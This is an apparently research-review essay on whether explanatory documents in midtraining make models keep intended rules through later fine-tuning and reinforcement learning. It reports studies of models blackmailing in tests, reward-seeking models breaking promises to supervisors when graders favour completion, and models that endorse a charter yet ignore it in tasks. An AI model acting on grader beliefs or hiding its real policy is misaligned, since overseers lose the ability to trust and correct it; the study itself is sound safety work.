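About half of the charter documents worked through a particular case, and the rest described the rules. The researchers suspected that the worked cases were acting as hidden demonstrations, so they replaced those for the two held-out clauses with the same amount of description. The paper reports that this reduced the improvement "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma. These figures could be the share of the improvement that remained, which would put compliance at about 44% in GLM-4.5-Air and 30% in Gemma, or the share that was lost, which would put it at about 28% and 33%.

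A further test with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model is easier to interpret. This time the researchers removed the worked cases for every clause, then used the ambiguous demonstrations, in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. The table shows what the models did when the two rules disagreed.

| Documents | Charter's crew, before demonstrations | Cheapest crew, before | Charter's crew, after | Cheapest crew, after |
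|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, with worked cases | 38% | 17% | 65% | 29% |
| Charter, description only | 38% | 16% | 37% | 57% |
| Unrelated | 7% | 3% | 22% | 69% |

Straight after midtraining, before the demonstrations, the two sets of charter documents had produced the same preference, so a developer who tested the models then would have thought the sets equally good. After the demonstrations, the model trained on worked cases still favoured the charter by about two to one, while the model trained only on descriptions favoured the cheapest crew. Each figure comes from one training run, and neither set of documents helped this smaller model much with the held-out clauses.

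Removing the worked cases from the *profit* documents made almost no difference. The model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with them and 79% without. This may be because worked cases mainly help with rules that are hard to apply, and finding the lowest total takes only simple addition.

### Reasons that don't lead to the rule

These results seem to favour examples over reasons, but the comparison was between a full worked case and a description with a little justification. Baines and colleagues print two company memos about the deferral clause. The descriptive one includes a reason for counting deferrals, which is that it recognises what a crew has recently put up with, and a short illustration with two crews. The other has full figures for four crews that tie on the first two measures, followed by a correction of an operator who skipped the deferrals and went straight to registry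 rank.

A reader could not work out the clause from its justification. Someone who knows that the charter is supposed to be fair might guess that a busy crew should stand aside, but not that the limit is three runs a week. Knowing this would help even less in working out whether deferrals come before or after registry rank. By contrast, a person who cares about honesty and human oversight doesn't need a separate rule against blackmailing Kyle.

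This may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two groups' findings. On the proof view of explanations, a reason can teach a rule that the examples don't show only if the rule follows from the reason and what the learner already knows. If this view is right, explanations should help most with conduct that follows from a value, while conventions would need examples or very precise descriptions. Neither study tests this directly.

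### Python 4

Baines and colleagues tried a second set of held-out rules in an invented programming language, "Python 4". Its documents describe eight departures from real Python. Four appeared in the fine-tuning demonstrations, including a double semicolon at the end of every line and lists that count from one. The other four appeared only in the documents:

- the symbol @ multiplies lists of lists as matrices;
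- a negative index removes an item, so "abcd"[-3] gives "abd";
- the logical operators are in capitals, as in AND;
- large numbers need separators, as in 12_345.

The researchers then wrote problems that each called for one rule, and measured how often the models used it.

| Model | Demonstrated rules, before fine-tuning | After 1,024 examples | Held-out rules, before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
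|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 16% | 83% | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 39% | 88% | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 76% | 91% | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Models trained without the Python 4 documents almost never used the held-out rules, so the documents had clearly taught those rules. Fine-tuning on the other four rules then undid much of this learning. In the smallest model, use of @ for matrices fell from 94% to 2%. There were exceptions, such as a version of the 31-billion-parameter model trained on fewer documents, where use of capitalised operators rose from 23% to 56%. When the researchers added reinforcement learning in a separate run, use of the held-out rules increased but levelled off at about 20%.

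Nothing in the demonstrations contradicted the held-out rules. The researchers had chosen problems whose reference solutions didn't need those rules, so the models saw hundreds of correct Python 4 programs without them. A model might reasonably have concluded that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes. Its test scores would not have revealed the mistake, because the models solved more problems after fine-tuning, including those whose reference solutions used a held-out rule. They mostly solved these with workarounds, such as multiplying matrices without @.

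Digit grouping has the most obvious purpose of the held-out rules, since it makes large numbers easier to read. All six models that had Python 4 documents, taken together, also retained it best after the longer fine-tuning, averaging 32%, compared with 11% to 24% for the other three rules. This is only weak evidence that reasons helped, because real Python allows underscores in numbers and the models would already have seen them.

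### Explaining what not to do

People often explain a rule by mentioning the one it replaces, as in "we don't decide by price, because a cheap item can still be unsaleable". This may be risky with language models. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, *Negation Neglect*, as evidence that models can fail to learn negations in their training documents. Such a model might read a careful account of why clerks should ignore price and come to associate clerks with price. The owl experiment also suggested this, since an instruction to hate owls worked about as well as an instruction to love them.

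Both groups partly avoided explanations that contrast the intended rule with a wrong one. The charter documents were not written to name the profit rule and reject it, and Anthropic's instructions for writing documents forbid examples of Claude misbehaving. Their results therefore provide little evidence about such explanations.

### Explanations for trial-and-error learners

Researchers added explanations to the training of other AI systems before they used them in midtraining. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, and compared explanations of objects' properties with explanations of why a choice had or hadn't earned a reward.

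In three-dimensional tasks, explanations of properties helped more than explanations of rewards, and either kind was better than none. Reward explanations helped more when agents had to learn how to run experiments. On the hard levels, agents learned nothing without them and did best with both kinds. Which kind helps more seems to depend on what the learner is missing. Later work on language models hasn't explored this much. For instance, Anthropic's better replies combined several kinds of reason, so we can't tell from the comparison between 15% and 3% which of them mattered.

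### People who explain examples to themselves

Psychologists can keep the examples the same and change one line of the instructions. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people eight robots of two invented types, "glorps" and "drents". A rule based on body shape fitted six of the eight, since most glorps were square and most drents were round. A less obvious rule fitted all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat feet.

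Half of the participants explained why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half described it.

| Task | Found the foot rule | Used the body rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 26 | 14 | 35 |
| Describe | 6 | 40 | 29 |

The describers mentioned feet more often, and they remembered most of the robots better. Explaining therefore did more than draw attention to the feet. It seems to have made people look for a rule without exceptions. In a second experiment, 48 of 120 people who explained two of the robots aloud found the foot rule, compared with 16 of 120 who only thought aloud.

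Nobody in these experiments received a reason, and the word "glorp" didn't suggest one. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) added relevant knowledge by calling the two types "outdoor" and "indoor" robots for half of their 407 students, which gives pointed and flat feet an obvious use. They also changed the robots so that two rules fitted all eight examples, one about feet and one about which antenna was shorter. New robots that combined the features differently then showed which rule each student had used.

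| Labels | Task | Foot rule | Antenna rule | Similarity to a studied robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorp, drent | study freely | 36% | 21% | 42% |
| Outdoor, indoor | study freely | 30% | 16% | 50% |
| Glorp, drent | explain | 32% | 60% | 7% |
| Outdoor, indoor | explain | 61% | 30% | 7% |

This design has the same four-way structure as the test for binding. The interaction for the foot rule is 61 − 32 − 30 + 36 = 35 percentage points. Students who studied freely gained nothing from the helpful labels, so having the relevant knowledge wasn't enough. They had to use it to explain the examples. (In Pazzani's balloon experiments a single mention of inflation was enough, perhaps because those students had to predict each outcome.)

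Williams and Lombrozo then tested several other interpretations. Extra effort doesn't account for the result, because it held when they compared explainers with people who wrote down their thoughts, and the explainers wrote no more than they did. In another experiment, most participants noticed both rules, and explaining still pushed them towards the one that the labels supported. Explaining therefore worked partly by influencing which known rule people chose.

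In the last experiment, which bears on the associative view, some participants heard that the robots' makers had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Explaining then no longer increased their use of the label-related feature when they classified robots. If the word "outdoor" simply drew attention to feet, the coin toss should have made no difference. The result was less clear when participants estimated how common each feature was, because those who explained still expected the label-related feature to distinguish the two types better than the other feature, even with random labels.

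However, in the first two experiments of the 2013 paper, explainers who found one rule were less likely than the others to find a second. This could matter for something like the charter, where one set of demonstrations has to teach several clauses.

A later study, *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, separated thinking of the right rule from judging it against the evidence, and found that explaining helps people think of the rule. The charter documents may have similarly helped models generate the right rule.

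These participants wrote their own explanations, whereas a model in midtraining learns to predict explanations it did not write. Fine-tuning on reasoned replies is closer to what the participants did, because the model learns to give reasons in its own answers, but it still imitates a finished explanation rather than searching for one.

### Changing only the reason

Researchers could separate the effect of reasons from that of good writing by attaching two different reasons to the same decisions. Every model would get the manager's ambiguous refund decisions, each with one added sentence of the same length. The sentence would be about resale for one group and about the cost of inspecting cheap returns for the other. The same writer would produce both versions, and reviewers would check that neither is clearer or more polished. If the reasons affect what the models learn, the resale group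 should refuse the opened £12 item more often, whereas the two groups should treat it alike if only the quality of the writing matters.

A third group would get a sentence that only states the rule, such as "we approve unopened items". This group should do as well as the resale group on the £12 item. The two groups should differ on the advent calendar, because only the resale reason gives grounds for refusing a sealed item.

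Another version could test whether reasons help only with rules that follow from them. Half of the models would read documents that describe a new charter's clauses and say its purpose is to prevent crew exhaustion. The other half would read equally long documents that only describe the clauses. The demonstrations would leave out two clauses, one that rests any crew just back from a long voyage and one that breaks ties alphabetically. Knowing the purpose should improve compliance with the first clause but have no effect on the second. If it improved both equally, the models would probably be responding to something other than the reason.

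## How much contrary training overturns an explanation

A manager who has explained that returned goods must be resalable may still occasionally accept a cheap kettle with a broken seal. An assistant who sees this has to decide whether the manager made a mistake or had another rule in mind. Developers of language models have a similar problem, because nobody can check every demonstration in a large training set, and some will contradict the values that earlier documents explained.

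Baines and colleagues measured how much such contradictions weaken an explanation's effect. In the main version of their ship-dispatch experiment, the charter and the profit rule agreed on all 8,192 demonstrations. The researchers then replaced 164 of these, or 2%, with cases in which the rules disagreed and the clerk picked the cheapest crew. After this change, GLM-4.5-Air with charter documents followed the charter in 13% of discriminating cases, down from 90%. When they instead gave the model with profit documents 164 demonstrations of a clerk who followed the charter at the company's expense, its rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

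### Two percent of the data, all of the evidence

Each cell below gives the share of discriminating cases in which GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew, followed by the share in which it chose the cheapest.

| Documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
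| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

In the bottom middle cell, the other 38% of answers were unreadable. After the contrary demonstrations, the model with profit documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew, so the paper overstates the result when it describes the demonstrations as reversing the preference in both directions.

Baines and colleagues stress how little contrary data this took. The charter documents came to 190 million tokens, while the replies in the 164 contrary demonstrations, the only part the model trained on, probably came to between 1,000 and 4,000. The result is less strange than that comparison suggests, because those 164 were the only demonstrations in the fine-tuning data that distinguished the two rules, and all of them favoured profit. The other 8,028 were ambiguous and fit both rules, so the profit rule fits all 8,192 demonstrations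 and the charter fits only 8,028. Carelessness can't explain the 164 departures from the charter, because a careless clerk would also have got some of the ambiguous cases wrong, and this clerk never did.

The fall from 90% to 13% is what we would expect of a Bayesian learner. In the earlier odds calculation for refunds, a single contrary approval was enough to cancel an explanation worth 19 to 1. After 164 contrary approvals, only a learner that was initially almost certain of the charter would still follow it.

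The developer knows the 164 demonstrations are mistakes, but the model lacks this information. An explanation could perhaps supply it too, for instance by describing how clerks sometimes give in to a low price and why auditors count those decisions as errors. The charter documents contained no deliberate mention of the profit rule, so this experiment didn't test whether such a warning would work.

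### How much of the explanation was left

We can judge the documents more fairly by how much they still helped after the contrary demonstrations. With ambiguous demonstrations only, GLM-4.5-Air's odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one were 90 to 7 with charter documents and 37 to 55 without, so the documents made the odds about 19 times as high. On the Bayesian view, this advantage should remain after any number of contrary demonstrations.

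The next table gives the advantage for both kinds of document, calculated from the paper's full results. A value of 1 means the documents made no difference.

| Model | Charter documents, ambiguous only | Charter documents, 2% contrary | Profit documents, ambiguous only | Profit documents, 2% contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19 | 2.9 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 4.1 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
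| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 7.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Only the profit documents in GLM-4.5-Air behaved roughly as the Bayesian formula predicts. Everywhere else the contrary demonstrations wiped out most of the advantage. In the larger Gemma model, the copy with charter documents ended up following the charter *less* often than the copy without them, 5% against 10%. I would not read much into that reversal, or into any single cell

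Each figure comes from one training run, and the odds are sensitive to rounding because the percentages are small. An earlier GLM-4.5-Air run with about a tenth as many charter documents kept most of its advantage, which fell from 5.3 to 4.4.

Still, five of the six comparisons agree in direction, probably because later steps of fine-tuning undo earlier training. More documents did little to slow this. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter after the contrary demonstrations from 13% to 17%.

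A few well-chosen demonstrations can also strengthen the intended behaviour. Without any charter documents, 164 demonstrations that favoured the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate from 37% to 77%. In the larger Gemma model, the same demonstrations gave a rate of 85%, compared with 75% for the documents with ambiguous data. In the smaller Gemma model, both approaches gave 65%. Combining the documents with these demonstrations gave 92%, 91% and 88% in the three models. A developer who can foresee the conflict should therefore demonstrate the right answer to it, and adding the documents may still help.

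### Demonstrations that contradict one another

Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% followed the charter against the price and 10% followed the price against the charter. This mixture removed most of the effect of both kinds of document. A Bayesian choosing between these two rules would instead expect the explanation to matter as much as before, because the roughly 820 demonstrations on each side cancel out.

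This looks worse for the Bayesian view than the 2% result does, though the view could still explain it. Each rule now fails about 820 times, so a learner might conclude that the clerk follows neither and decides conflicts more or less at random. If nothing in a request reveals which kind of conflict it is, a model also gets its best fine-tuning score by giving each of the two crews about half the probability, whatever it read beforehand. An explanation might have more effect if the demonstrations left out some kinds of conflict, but the experiment did not test this.

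### Raising the price of fairness

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would abandon the charter when following it became expensive. They set the ratio between the price of the charter's crew and the lowest price to a series of values. After ambiguous demonstrations, the models with charter documents followed the charter about equally often at every ratio. After the 164 contrary demonstrations, they followed it much less often as the extra cost rose.

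These models may have been trading fairness against money, which neither rule allows, but a model that was only trying to choose the cheapest crew might produce the same curve if it was bad at arithmetic, since close totals are harder to tell apart. When designing the task, the researchers found that models did not reliably make the profitable choice with narrower price differences, so they widened the range. Printing each crew's total in the request would help separate the two interpretations. A model that had only struggled with the sums should then choose the cheapest crew at every ratio, while the choices of a model weighing fairness against money should still depend on the size of the price gap.

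### Two hundred bad replies among ten thousand

The dispatch experiment had no discriminating cases to counter the contrary demonstrations. In another experiment, where contrary demonstrations were heavily outnumbered, Baines and colleagues reproduced part of the work by Li and colleagues with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They trained the models on documents about a specification for how an AI should behave, then on nearly 10,000 replies that followed it, and replaced a share of those replies with ones that went against it. They measured how often the models took harmful actions in tests like the one in which Claude could resort to blackmail.

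With the documents and no contrary replies, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of tests. The rate rose to 31% when 2% of the replies, about 200, were contrary, and to 67% when 20% were, the same as for a model trained on neither the documents nor the replies. Without the documents, the rates were higher, at 44% with no contrary replies and 65% with 2%. Qwen3 was more resistant, starting at 11% and returning to its untrained rate of 51% only when 80% of the replies were contrary.

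The jump from 6% to 31% is harder to justify than the dispatch result, because 49 replies followed the specification for every one that opposed it. A learner that treated the bad replies as mistakes should have ignored them, and one that copied the mixture should have misbehaved about 2 percentage points more often, not 25. A few bad replies can apparently have a wide effect on behaviour in situations the training data never covered, as in emergent misalignment.

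The original paper reported that the documents made models robust to contrary replies. Baines and colleagues found an inconsistency in that paper that may explain why their results differ. One chart starts at about 50% misbehaviour for Qwen2.5 with documents and no contrary replies, which leaves little room for a rise, but elsewhere the paper gives 5% for the same condition. When they retested the model that Li and colleagues had released, it scored about 3%. But they had to recreate the contrary replies and the training code, so the two experiments may also differ in other ways.

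### When rewards replace demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can weaken an explanation even if no reward favours a competing rule. Baines and colleagues trained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on charter documents. To get a model that could reason, they added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version. They then rewarded this model for correct answers to ambiguous assignments.

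After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the charter documents raised this model's rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points in the paper's main comparison, or 20 in its full table of results. After reinforcement learning in which the model answered immediately, the difference was only 8 points, and the models with and without the documents both mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, the documents' moderate effect on following the charter shrank slightly after reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow the list of crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten the remaining clauses or was disregarding them.

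One possible explanation is that the charter is harder to apply. In fine-tuning, the model is given the right answer, however hard it would be to work out. In reinforcement learning, it has to find the answer itself, and it may do so more reliably by adding up prices than by working through qualifications and tie-breaks. Attempts that use prices would then earn more rewards, even though both rules give the same answer.

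OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports weak effects in a different setting. Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts about AI systems that behaved well. A second copy got texts about systems that behaved badly, and a third got neither kind. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

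On multiple-choice questions similar to the texts, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On seven tests of conversation, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples differed clearly on only two, and on one of these the model with bad examples did better. Both did at least as well as the model with neither. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the three were indistinguishable on average. The researchers suggest that reading about the subject at all may have mattered more than whether the AI in the text behaved well. That would resemble the result of the owl experiment.

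Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training a model on documents about its constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. They gave one copy of a small Claude model only general fine-tuning, and trained three others on the documents followed by different kinds of fine-tuning. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The three copies trained on the documents kept their advantage on tests of harmful shortcuts, knowledge of the constitution and general conduct, and the researchers concluded that the documents and the rewards reinforced each other.

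These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments differed in almost everything that might matter.

| | Baines and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | rules for dispatch clerks | AI systems behaving well or badly | Claude's constitution and stories about good AI conduct |
| What earned rewards | the crew that both rules select | correct answers in maths, coding and reasoning | harmless behaviour |
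| Tests | cases where the rules disagree | questions, conversations and independent tasks | harmful shortcuts, the constitution and general conduct |
| Effect of documents afterwards | small | clear only on questions close to the documents | persisted |

The documents' effects lasted when the rewards favoured the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training tasks reward cheating. OpenAI's experiment also had no demonstrations of the values in the documents, so it tested whether spillover lasts, not whether an explanation changes what a model learns from examples.

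Training without any explanatory documents can also make good behaviour hard to undo. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its medical answers worsened only somewhat less than those of a comparison model, but its behaviour on unrelated tests worsened far less. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the rewards for good traits may not explain the whole difference.

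### Endorsing the charter and ignoring it

Baines and colleagues tested whether a developer could detect a failed explanation by asking the model about it. They used two copies of GLM-4.5-Air that had read the same charter documents. One followed the charter in 90% of discriminating cases, and the other, after the 164 contrary demonstrations, followed it in 13%. They gave both copies a quiz with 14 questions on each clause. They also asked each copy how it would choose a crew, how it would handle everyday problems such as breaking a tie between two equally qualified nurses, and how it would resolve conflicts between rules and profit, such as when a fairness policy requires giving the next order to one supplier but another is cheaper.

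The two copies were nearly identical in their knowledge of the charter, how readily they recited it and how often they endorsed following rules over profit. The demonstrations had taught them to fill in a line of a ledger but had barely changed their responses in conversation.

Reminding a model of what it knows doesn't seem to help much. In tests of the larger Gemma 3 model, telling it to follow the charter by name had no significant effect, whereas including the full rules in the request did. So a model that can recite a rule when asked won't necessarily use it in a task.

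What a model says about values can sometimes indicate how it will act. Among the experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitutional documents, those that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also tended to blackmail less. Those models had no contrary demonstrations that could make their actions differ from their answers. Even so, they answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

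Training might also make a model's reports more accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to report whether its answer would change if part of the request, such as a hint from the user, were removed. The explanations used for training described the model's earlier behaviour, and a penalty kept its behaviour from drifting far. Where its old and new behaviour still differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. The effect disappeared without the penalty.

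This suggests that it would be better to ask the dispatch models to predict their own choices than to ask whether they approve of the charter. In one demonstration, Kest is both the qualified crew and the cheapest, at 405 coins. Researchers could ask the model whether its answer would change if Kest cost 765, then raise the price and compare the prediction with what the model does.

### Changing a belief to find the motive

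Even a model that always picks the charter's crew might do so because it expects to be rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, will reward. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike.

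The method gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trains on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other trains on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Both then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its score should break the promise more often in the first case, and one that cares about what its developers want should break it more often in the second.

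The researchers used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning apparently made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

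Baines and colleagues put these beliefs into documents rather than the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They also did not rely on the model's written reasoning, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. They cite work by Vella Zarb and colleagues (2026) that also uses implanted knowledge to distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour.

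The persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found may not show that Claude had absorbed the constitution. A model that had learned from the documents what its graders would like could also improve under rewards for harmlessness. Nothing in their results suggests that Claude was doing this. The tests they report can't rule it out, but the method could, using contrasting documents about the grader.

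### People who explain in spite of the exceptions

The 164 contrary demonstrations made models drop the rule they had read about. People who are explaining may do the opposite and hold on to a broad pattern despite exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder ran two experiments on learning categories, one with artefacts and one with a social subject. Explaining hindered learning when the pattern had exceptions, because it encouraged people to look for broad patterns and overgeneralise. *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers on predicting how individuals behave. It examined whether explaining makes people look for regularities even when these hinder learning.

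This contrasts with the robot experiments, where explaining helped people find a rule that fitted all eight examples. When the only broad pattern has exceptions, a learner also has to remember which cases break it, and looking for a general reason helps little with that.

Whether overlooking exceptions is a failure depends on whether the exceptions are correct. In the category experiments they were, so people who overlooked them made mistakes. If a training set contains a few bad demonstrations, though, a developer would want the learner to overlook them. Having a model explain each demonstration as it learns might therefore protect a rule better than having it read explanations beforehand. It might equally lead the model to invent a good reason for each bad demonstration. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

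### Pricing an explanation in demonstrations

The most useful next experiment would use far fewer contrary demonstrations. By 164, the models had already made most of the shift, so the results don't show how it developed. Researchers could fine-tune copies with and without charter documents on 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 contrary demonstrations, with several runs at each number because a single demonstration may have an unusual effect. They could then measure an explanation's strength by how many contrary demonstrations it takes to cancel it.

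The shape of the curves would also help distinguish the views of how explanations work. Curves that stay the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale would fit the Bayesian view, and a slow start followed by a rapid change would fit the view that a purpose selects features. If fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned from the documents, the curves should converge from the start.

The method of Højmark and colleagues would work well for testing motives in the dispatch task. Suppose new documents state that the port, not the company, pays each crew's fee for setting out. In the demonstration with Kest, the company's cost then falls from 405 coins to 365 for Kest and from 510 to 275 for Uvara. A model that acts to save the company money should switch to Uvara, while one that follows the charter should stay with Kest. A model that has merely learned to add up every figure in the quote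 would also stay with Kest, but an ordinary discriminating case would reveal this.

For reinforcement learning, an experiment should vary only the reward. Copies of one model with the same charter documents could train on three sets of assignments. In the first, both rules would always earn the reward. In the second, a few cases would reward only following the charter, and in the third, a few would reward only choosing the cheapest crew. If the documents' influence lasts only in copies whose rewards favour the charter, then whether the rewards agree with the documents would explain much of the difference between Anthropic's results and the others.
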